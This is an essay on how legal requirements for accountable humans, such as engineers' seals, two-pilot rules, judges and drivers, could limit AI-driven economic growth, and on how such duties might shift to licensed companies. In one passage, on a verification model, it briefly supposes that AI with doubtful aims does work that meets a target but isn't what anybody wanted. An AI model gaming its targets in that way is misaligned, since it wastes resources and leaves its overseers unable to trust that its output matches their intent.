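In his model, people or computers can do any task. The amount of task ω (omega) that gets done is

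X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L(ω) is the human labour spent on it, Q(ω) is the computing power spent on it, and α(ω) is the computing power needed to replace one unit of that labour. Restrepo makes two assumptions. One is that AI advances until α(ω) is finite for every task, so that enough computing power can do anything a person can. The other is that total computing power keeps growing without limit.

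He proves from these assumptions that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If only people could do some bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, so each extra unit would become more valuable. Eventually, doing more of the task would be worth almost any amount of computing power. Automating it takes a finite amount, so the economy would do so. Once all bottleneck work is automated, output grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. People may still do supplementary work where automation isn't worth the computing power.

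An accountable-human requirement violates the assumption that α(ω) is finite. No amount of computing power can produce a lawfully sealed drawing without an engineer, so α for sealing is legally infinite. This makes no difference to long-run growth if sealing is supplementary work, but the proof fails if it is bottleneck work.

The damage then depends on how strongly the reserved work complements everything else. With ρ = −1, output hits a ceiling, as in the car example. If the complementarity is weaker, output grows more slowly but never stops growing. Suppose output equals X^0.9 × Z^0.1, where Z is a fixed amount of reserved human work and X is everything else. If X grows by 20% a year, output grows by about 18%, so the requirement slows growth only slightly. The licence holders who do the reserved work would collect a tenth of all income, however rich the economy became.

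Restrepo's examples don't settle whether the work that the law reserves for humans is a bottleneck or supplementary. He lists judicial work as possibly supplementary, alongside the arts, hospitality and customer support. His possible bottlenecks include decision making, energy, logistics, science and the upkeep of infrastructure. A judge's job is to make decisions, so it could belong on either list. It probably makes more sense to classify individual cases than judicial work as a whole. A divorce can wait without stopping anything else, but a lawsuit that holds up a power station delays everyone who would have used its electricity. Restrepo says the boundary will depend on what people come to want and what alternatives they have.

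In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that output may be able to grow without limit even if AI cannot do every kind of work, as long as it can do some set of tasks whose expansion is sufficient by itself. In one production function they give as an example, expanding any single task is enough. In such an economy, a legislature could reserve many tasks for people without stopping growth, provided it left one such set open to AI.

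They also give a reason to think that reserved work could become more important over time. Restrepo's function combines what firms can produce with what consumers want, and it assumes that people want goods in the same proportions as they get richer, when they actually shift their spending towards services such as health care and education. Requiring a physician's approval may therefore limit growth only slightly at today's incomes, but much more once people can afford almost everything else. On the other hand, scarce materials such as rare earth minerals might limit growth before professionals' hours do, in which case relaxing the law would achieve little.

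### AI that may only advise

Some rules restrict AI to giving advice. China's top court, for example, lets judges use AI results only as a supplementary reference. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models how such a restriction affects output and pay.

Each person in the model has one unit of time and a certain level of knowledge. Anyone who takes on work meets a problem and must solve it to produce anything. If she can't, she may ask someone who knows more, which uses some of that person's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and keep experts for the problems the others can't solve. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can take on work itself or advise others. A non-autonomous agent, limited by technology or regulation, can only advise.

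Suppose an economy has 100 people who can't solve any of its problems themselves, and enough computing power for 1,000 AI agents that can each solve 80% of them. If the agents are autonomous, they can take on 1,000 problems and solve 800. If they may only advise, a person has to take on each problem, so the economy attempts 100 and solves 80. Most of the computing power sits idle. In the full model, computing power becomes so plentiful that its price falls to zero, and output is always lower than with autonomous AI.

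Restricting AI to giving advice helps the least knowledgeable people, who get cheap expert advice without having to compete with AI for routine work. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI because it can take over routine work and leave them the hard cases, while AI that only advises competes with them as advisers. Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulating autonomy involves a trade-off between output and equality.

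Professional licensing would change who benefits from AI. In the model, anybody may take on any work with AI's help, so someone with little training can do an expert's job. If only licensed engineers may take on bridge projects, an unlicensed builder gains nothing from an excellent AI adviser, and the licence holders keep the work. The result for experts also assumes that AI knows less than the best of them. Ide and Talamàs find that autonomous AI makes the most knowledgeable people worse off once it matches their knowledge.

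The loss of output comes from tying each piece of work to a fixed amount of a person's time. That resembles a presence rule, or a deciding rule under which the judge must work through every file. A signing rule can leave much less computing power idle, because the AI can start and finish the work alone and one engineer can approve many designs.

### Checks that buyers want and checks that the law compels

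Catalini and colleagues argue that the need for people to verify AI's work will limit growth even where no law requires it. They reject Restrepo's conclusion that output can simply grow with computing power. In their view, AI can produce any amount of work, but the work is worth having only if people can verify it, and people have limited time to do so.

In the paper's model, the useful supply of measurable work is T + s × L, where T is the time people spend doing this work, L is the work AI agents do, and s is the share of L that people can verify at an acceptable cost. Verifying a task costs w × t/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is how long a result takes to prove right or wrong, and S is the expert's experience. A buyer pays for verification only if it costs less than a budget, B. More experienced experts work faster but charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, verification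 gets more expensive, which the paper calls "verification cost disease".

The claim that verification limits growth follows partly from the model's assumption that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful output. Some of this work is also assumed to do harm by using up resources on things that meet a target but aren't what anybody wanted. These assumptions are sensible for AI whose aims are in doubt, but too pessimistic for a system known to make one dangerous error in 10,000 designs, since nearly all of its designs would pass a check. People can also use random sampling to confirm a system's general reliability, and the human time this takes doesn't grow with output.

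A buyer can skip verification that the law doesn't require. Suppose engineers' pay has risen fivefold, so that the 20-hour check on a bridge design costs $10,000, and the client thinks it is worth $5,000. She would skip the check, accept the risk and build the bridge, unless a sealing law forced her to pay the $10,000 or do without the bridge. A legal requirement therefore keeps limiting growth even after buyers decide that checking costs more than it is worth, which is when voluntary checking would stop.

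Liability is a milder form of compulsion. Catalini and colleagues point out that strict liability and insurance premiums raise B, the amount a firm will spend on verification. If the client's insurer charged $6,000 more for an unchecked bridge, the check would be worth $11,000 to her and she would buy it. But after thousands of AI-designed bridges had stood for years, the insurer could cut the surcharge and the checks would stop, whereas a sealing law would still require them until it was repealed.

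The client's choice may be bad for other people, and she bears only part of the loss if the bridge falls on them. This is one reason to require a human by law. The requirement can be worth the growth it prevents, at least until the AI's errors become very rare.

### Simulations of slow and fast automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American private business had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This is the nearest thing to a historical estimate of how much growth a general ban on further automation would prevent.

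The estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, which they call "heroic measurement". With other plausible values of σ, the loss ranges from 57% to more than 100% of productivity growth. Accountable-human requirements also cover far fewer tasks than a freeze on everything would.

They then simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up research and research brings more automation. They run it at two rates of progress. At the slow rate, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. At the fast rate, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. For each rate they try three endings: people stop doing any tasks by some date, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or 3% of tasks stay human forever.

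A law that permanently reserved 3% of tasks for people would produce the last of these endings, if those tasks were essential and nobody could shorten them. Growth would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their own tasks. All the income would go to the people doing the reserved work, because everything else would be practically free.

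How soon this would matter depends on the pace of automation. In the slow version, the three endings look the same for the next 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. If a legislature reserved tasks for people today, nobody would notice the effect in growth statistics this century. In the fast version, annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks have to stay human. Infinite income means only that the model no longer describes a real economy, but growth would be extremely fast by then. A newer simulation, in Jones's slides from May 2026, raises annual growth in 2040 to 13%.

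Critics think even the fast version is too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model, innovation improves all tasks generally, although firms have strong incentives to aim it at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers can grow with investment, and treats AI research like any other research, so AI can't specifically speed up its own development. Its parameters come from decades of data that mostly predate modern AI.

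Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that growth will reach at least 30% a year, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, by 2040. It argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour. It predicts that this will happen around 2030, when general-purpose robots can do physical work about as well as people. Bottlenecks such as energy would remain, but people's slow improvement would no longer limit growth.

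These are good objections to a forecast based on what machines can't do, but they have less force where the obstacle is a law. Even much better robots can't remove the human labour from a task that a statute reserves for people. If the critics are right about everything else, legal requirements could be among the last human bottlenecks, and they would start to limit growth decades sooner than in the slow simulation.

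Coey's suggestion about directed innovation applies to signing rules. Firms could aim their research at whatever takes up the engineer's time, for example by building software that lays out the evidence for each design decision so that she can check it in minutes. Coey also notes that Jones and Tonetti have either a person or a machine perform each task, although people often do tasks together with AI, as they would under a signing rule. The simulations with permanent human tasks therefore describe pilots better than engineers, because better AI can raise an engineer's output per hour but mostly can't raise a pilot's.

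### Engineers, auditors, judges and pilots

Each requirement's effect on growth depends on how much human time it takes per unit of output and whether the rest of the economy can grow without more of that output.

| Profession | Human time per unit | Can other output grow without more of it? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Hours per design, which AI can cut if the board allows it | Partly. Most manufactured goods need no seal, but roads, power plants and large buildings do | Small if boards accept short checks; slower construction, and perhaps slower growth, if they don't |
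| Auditor | The lead partner's hours per audit, which rise with the number of companies more than with their size | Yes. A company can grow many times over and still need one audit a year | Higher audit fees, with almost no effect on growth |
| Judge | Hours per case, with a minimum set by reading and hearings | Mostly. Few transactions end in court, but some cases hold up large projects | Delay and legal costs; slower growth only where cases block essential projects |
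| Pilot | Two pilot-hours per hour of flight, whatever the software can do | Mostly. Much of the economy doesn't depend on flying more | Higher fares and freight rates, and a limit on the growth of air travel |

The engineer's seal is the requirement most likely to cover bottleneck work. In Restrepo's model, growth comes from expanding computing power, and computers need buildings and electricity, which need sealed drawings. But a firm that builds many similar data centres can reuse most of a design, so the engineer's hours per unit of computing power could become tiny. The greater danger to growth is a strict reading of a test like North Carolina's. Engineers could then seal only what they can reproduce without AI, and shortening their checks wouldn't remove that limit.

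A required human can become very expensive without mattering to economic growth. Suppose the lead partner on a company's audit spends 250 hours on it, and her rate rises from $500 to $2,500 an hour. Her time would cost $625,000 instead of $125,000. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the extra $500,000 is 0.05% of revenue. That wouldn't make the company shrink, although a small company facing higher audit costs might delay listing its shares.

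The effect of courts on growth is harder to predict because nobody knows whether disputes would grow along with the economy. If trade and lawsuits both grew tenfold, courts would need ten times as many judge-hours unless each case took less time. AI is already reducing the time per case, as in Shenzhen. Companies can also settle or use arbitration, so ordinary commercial disputes needn't wait for a judge. Environmental and planning cases are the most likely to slow growth, because they can stop construction and the parties can't choose to have an AI arbitrator decide them instead.

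The two-pilot rule would raise fares by a smaller percentage than it raised pilots' pay. If pilots' pay made up a tenth of the cost of a flight and rose fivefold, the flight would cost 40% more. Passengers might still pay less than today if AI made aircraft and maintenance cheaper.

Airlines could also hire more pilots. The US has roughly 100,000 airline pilots in a labour force of more than 165 million. Ten times as many flights would take about a million pilots, which is still less than 1% of the labour force, and AI might have left plenty of people looking for work. But training them would be difficult, because US rules generally require 1,500 hours of flying before a pilot can work for an airline. The 900,000 new pilots would need 1.35 billion hours in total.

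## Whether the requirement would last or pass to companies

As a rule gets more expensive, more people have a reason to change it. Airlines that could not train 900,000 new pilots, for example, would press regulators to drop the second pilot. Legislators can keep the rule and let the public bear the cost, repeal it, or move the duty to an accountable company, meaning a firm that the law licenses and holds answerable in place of an individual professional or operator. A rule can also remain law but lose its effect without a vote if review becomes nominal, as it did with GMAC's affidavits.

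### The pressure to repeal

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could restrict AI for decades. If AI could raise output by several orders of magnitude, legislators would have a powerful incentive to remove any rule that prevented it, and firms to evade the rule. Governments also compete with each other, and they would probably not keep an agreement to go slowly because AI may bring a decisive military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they don't rule it out.

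Their historical example is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway. Samuel Slater, who had learned as an apprentice how a cotton mill worked, sailed for America in 1789 and soon had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

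The example fits AI models better than it fits the requirement for an engineer's seal. England was trying to stop knowledge from leaving, and a person could carry it out in his head. But a bridge in Texas, a flight from Chicago and a criminal trial in Ohio all have to follow the law that applies there. The argument is stronger for work that can be sent as a file or imported as part of a product.

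Rivalry between countries works more slowly for local services. A country that builds power stations faster will pull ahead, and its neighbours will eventually notice. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to attend a powered road vehicle, one of them walking 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but light vehicles still needed someone walking in front until 1896, by which time French and German firms had been selling motor cars for several years. Rules that cost little can last much longer. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for more than 75 years, although drivers in nearly every other state filled their own tanks. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 to 2023.

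Erdil and Besiroglu also treat the gains from AI as a single benefit, although legislators repeal rules one at a time. Suppose that ten presence rules each reserve 1% of tasks for people and AI multiplies the input into all the others by 100. With ρ = −1 in the production function from the growth models, output rises about 9.2-fold. Repealing one of the ten rules raises that to 10.1-fold, a gain of 10%. Once nine are gone, output is about 50 times its original level, and repealing the last one doubles it. The first repeal is therefore the hardest to justify by its benefits, and each one strengthens the case for the next. Some reserved tasks limit output far more than others, so a sensible legislature would repeal the rules on those first.

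AI may also make accountable-human requirements stand out more by making it cheaper to comply with other regulation. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to take over much compliance work, such as tracking changes in the law and filing reports. The exceptions include tasks that need human input and rules that impose a fixed waiting period. A business that now sees the engineer's check as one regulatory cost among many might later see it as the main one.

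O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a new rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. A legislature could use a similar trigger to end the sealing requirement once AI designs reach a stated level of reliability. That would settle the terms before anyone knew exactly who would lose. Confirming that AI met a standard of one dangerous error in 10,000 designs would require checking about 30,000 of them.

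### What keeps a rule in place

Constitutions give the strongest protection, but to very few jobs. In the US, federal judges and criminal juries are very hard to replace because amending the Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The last amendment took effect in 1992. By contrast, a state can change its engineering law by an ordinary vote.

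Even for judges, the Constitution protects their positions more than their workload. Congress can send some disputes to government agencies, and companies can choose arbitration. In 2024, the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to do this when it ruled that people the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury if the agency seeks civil penalties. But a country could still have AI settle most of its commercial disputes without removing any judges.

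Licensed professions rely on politics to keep their requirements instead. Suppose a rule requiring an engineer's seal costs the public $1 billion a year, all of which goes to 50,000 engineers. Each engineer gains $20,000, while each of 330 million Americans loses about $3, so the engineers will write to their legislators and almost nobody else will. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases over the previous 40 years in which an American state had stopped licensing an occupation. In one of them, Alabama stopped licensing barbers but later started again.

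A profession may not stay united behind the requirement. The partners who own an audit firm might benefit if the firm could sign without naming an individual, even though their employees would not. Professionals also weaken their position by reviewing AI's work. Catalini and colleagues describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts turn their experience into the data that trains their replacements. When an engineer corrects an AI's drawings, for example, her corrections can help train the next version to work without her.

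Insurers can lead firms to keep an accountable human even where the law doesn't require one. In January 2026, new standard wordings let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A design firm that couldn't insure its AI's work would have a good reason to keep paying an engineer to check and sign it. But insurers make money by covering risks they can price, and a good record from a few thousand AI-designed bridges would help them price the risk of AI design. Their caution is therefore more likely to delay the end of human sign-off than to prevent it.

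Public opinion favours caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed the technology down. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules. In that poll, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 85% about driverless trucks, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. That is a demand for regulation, which a company could satisfy without a driver.

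People also seem to trust the cars more once they use them. In a University of California, Berkeley survey in San Francisco, 72.5% of riders trusted the safety of driverless cars, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of drivers. Some of the gap must exist because people who distrust the cars don't ride in them.

### The movement for human review

In the US, support for requiring human review has become an organised political movement. Khan finds that human-review provisions have surged in state legislatures since 2025. Unions often don't draft these bills, but they support many of them alongside professional associations and consumer groups. The coalition is broad because the same clause can protect both patients and nurses' jobs.

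Some of the bills would let workers overrule AI systems. A federal bill from 2025, the Right to Override Act, would let healthcare workers overrule a clinical system when they judge that best for the patient. California's SB 1011 would give staff who run critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. Other proposals would forbid employers to replace certain workers, including teachers, court reporters and therapists.

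Another California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That is fair to a nurse who could not have spotted the error, and it would keep her out of the moral crumple zone. But if she were also required to be present, the law would demand her time without making her accountable for the result. That may satisfy legislators who mainly want to preserve jobs, but those who want an accountable person would have to find one elsewhere, most likely at the hospital or the company that made the system.

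Khan worries that businesses will reduce workers to monitors of an automated process while telling the public that a human is involved. Most of the movement's laws are also less than two years old, and legislators passed them while human review was still fairly cheap, so they haven't faced the harder test of whether they would last if review became expensive.

The requirement's main opponents so far have been in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the state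 laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

These attempts would have had little effect on older accountable-human requirements. The ten-year ban targeted laws that regulate AI specifically and largely spared general laws that treat AI like anything else. A Texas statute that requires an engineer's seal on every public bridge, for example, doesn't mention AI. Congress could therefore have overridden the new human-review laws while leaving the requirements for an engineer, auditor or notary in place.

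### How a British driver's duties would pass to a company

Driving shows most clearly how a legislature can move a duty from a person to a company without leaving a gap in responsibility. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a car, or a type of car, if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to step in. The government must set safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

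Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally expected to be a company such as the manufacturer or software developer. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job, and it is responsible for ensuring the car continues to meet the standard. If nobody in the car needs to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. The UK government's *Written statement to Parliament* describes this as a shift of legal responsibility to the authorised entity while the vehicle drives itself.

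For the shift to be complete, the law also has to release the person from responsibility. Some self-driving cars will still need a "user-in-charge", someone who isn't driving but sits where she could take control. The UK Parliament gave her immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light. The immunity ends if the car asks her to take over and she hasn't done so by the end of a set period. She also remains responsible for tolls, for where the car is parked if she chooses to leave it, and for being qualified and fit to drive. Passengers in a car that needs no user-in-charge have none of a driver's duties.

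When an authorised car breaks a traffic law, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, make it compensate other road users, or fine it. It can set the maximum fine as a share of the company's turnover. It can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which would deter a company with thousands of cars more than any single fine.

Named people are still accountable, but for the information a company provides instead of for driving. The government can require each company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for this information. If the company gives false safety information or withholds what it must provide, the nominated individual is also guilty unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. Any senior manager who consented to the offence is guilty too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if honest information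 would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

If the company told the truth and the car still killed someone, nobody would be guilty of these offences. In effect, the government sets the kind of tolerance level that Simpson and Müller defend. The scheme also requires very little human time, because one nominated person can answer for the information about a million cars, just as two executives can certify the accounts of a company of any size.

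Most of the scheme is not yet in force. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the part that permits automated taxi and bus services took effect on May 15, 2026, and requires operators to get consent from local authorities or transport bodies. This gives opponents another way to stop these services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers drivers' job losses as well as road safety.

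Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service for paying passengers on September 3 under ordinary private hire licences. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. At the launch, no operator in London had finished the first stage of applying for the new permit. These taxis need a driver for as many hours as any other taxi, even when software does all the driving.

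### Driverless permits in California

California has allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2018, and its rules show what a state can require once a company is in charge. Under the current rules, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage must cover 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also present a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

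A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). But the California Assembly Transportation Committee found that these notices carry no set penalty. A human driver who broke the same rule would pay a fine and could eventually lose her licence.

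The state still requires people, but they can work far from the car. Remote assistants give a vehicle guidance when it can't handle a situation by itself, and remote drivers can take over the driving. Both need a driving licence, but it can be a foreign one, so they can work from abroad. Someone must answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once.

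A small staff overseeing driverless cars can be overwhelmed when many of them fail at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. Ordinary taxis would each have had a driver to move them out of the way.

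The state can also end a company's business. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misled it by pausing the video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors later shut down the robotaxi service. Cruise also admitted to filing a false report with federal safety regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Under Britain's law, once in force, a company's nominated individual could also go to prison over false safety information.

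### Drones, debt claims and prescriptions

US drone rules are moving in the same direction. A commercial drone flight now needs a certified remote pilot, who normally must keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight that would license the company instead of the pilot. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a company would need a permit for lower-risk work, such as delivering small packages, and a certificate for larger fleets, heavier aircraft or flights over more crowded areas.

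According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, a company with a certificate would need an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators to oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither position would require a pilot certificate. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that the company would become responsible for training. So the FAA would still require people to be on duty, but it would let the company decide whether they were good enough. If one coordinator could safely watch 20 drones, each hour of flight would take three minutes of a coordinator's time. The rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to Ryan (2026), *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

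England's legal regulator has gone less far. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it approved to provide legal services through AI. The system helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from a first polite letter through the steps of a small claim. The letter can cost as little as £2. The system must get the client's approval before it acts, and it may not suggest case law, because language models are prone to making it up.

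Named solicitors are still personally accountable for everything Garfield produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as any other. But the regulator did not require them to write each letter. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said at the launch that he was checking every output and planned to move to checking samples. At three minutes a letter, checking 10,000 letters would take him 500 hours, while checking one in 50 would take ten. With sampling, he would still be accountable for every letter, but his accountability would rest on how well he had tested and supervised the system.

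Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. A 2024 state law lets officials relax rules for companies in a supervised trial. Patients pay $4 per renewal and can request any of about 190 common drugs, excluding opioids and others with a high risk of abuse. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they went out. After that, the AI could issue renewals by itself and would send doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions much as it would a doctor's.

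The opening reviews take human time only once, however many patients come later. At five minutes each, 250 reviews take about 21 hours. Licensed professionals are still involved at other points, since one originally prescribed the drug and a pharmacist dispenses it. The trial therefore tests a narrow decision that another professional has, in effect, already made. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would go much further by letting AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved the system.

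### What a company can lose

Most of these arrangements replace a person who might lose her licence with a company that might lose money or its permission to operate. This substitution works best for compensation. A collapsed bridge could cost $100 million, far more than an engineer owns, so her employer or its insurer usually pays already. A 2018 British law made compensation simpler for car accidents. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

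A company may also respond better than a human engineer to the threat of paying damages. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. If a company sold 100,000 designs a year by the AI engineer that makes one $100 million error in every 10,000 designs, it should expect to cause $1 billion of damage a year. Spending $100 million a year on research would be worthwhile if it halved the error rate, because the company would avoid $500 million a year in damages. A human engineer who can't find the AI's errors can't reduce them in response to the same threat. The company also controls how the system behaves, or at least how carefully it is tested, so it is fairer to blame the company than the engineer.

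This fails if the company can't pay. A company with $50 million loses the same $50 million whether its designs cause $100 million of damage or $1 billion, so it has little reason to prevent the additional damage. Bridges may also fall decades after the company that designed them has closed. Regulators can require insurance or reserves, and Britain's test of "good financial standing" is one version of this. Catalini and colleagues expect a business they call "liability-as-a-service" to develop, in which firms compete on their ability to guarantee what AI does. But an insurer that covers one AI system nationwide could face hundreds of claims at once from a single blind spot. Human engineers' mistakes are mostly unrelated, which makes them easier to insure.

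Scholars disagree about how much AI policy should rely on liability. O'Keefe and Frazier cite Gabriel Weil, who argues that liability should be the core of AI policy, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from the experience of cybersecurity that liability and insurance will be inadequate. How well liability works probably varies by profession. A fallen bridge or a crashed car leaves obvious damage that a court can value, but the harm from a careless audit is harder to trace, and someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that there was an error to sue over. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes software producers strictly liable for injuries and damaged property, but not for purely financial losses like those from a bad audit or a refused loan.

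A regulator may be reluctant to take away a company's licence, which is a much heavier penalty than a fine. When a board suspends one engineer, others can take over her projects, but if a single company's AI designed half of a state's bridges, suspending it would halt half of the work. California's DMV faced a smaller version of this problem in August 2023, when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could then penalize Cruise only by suspending or revoking a permit, so it instead got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours or territory, or require a person in the vehicle.

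A personal licence also gives an employee some power to refuse. An engineer whose boss tells her to seal a bad design can say that the board would end her career, and the boss can't lawfully proceed without someone's seal. If the company held the licence, nobody inside it would have that veto, and its managers would lose money every time they stopped the system. The power to refuse would have to come from outside the company. In California, emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. That works for a visible fire, but an official outside a design firm would find it much harder to notice a bad connection in a design.

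A company can answer questions quite well. Britain's Act will allow the government to make a company send a particular employee to an interview. An employee who lies, or who refuses to answer without a reasonable excuse, can go to prison for up to two years. Investigators can therefore question a human after something goes wrong, without the law requiring one to approve each journey. This would satisfy many people who want to know why a car killed someone, but it does less for those who want somebody to blame, unless the company deceived the regulator or a manager did something else wrong.

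None of this meets the demand for judgment by an equal. A company could compensate a man its AI judge wrongly convicted, and prosecutors could charge the company with a crime, but no court could imprison it.
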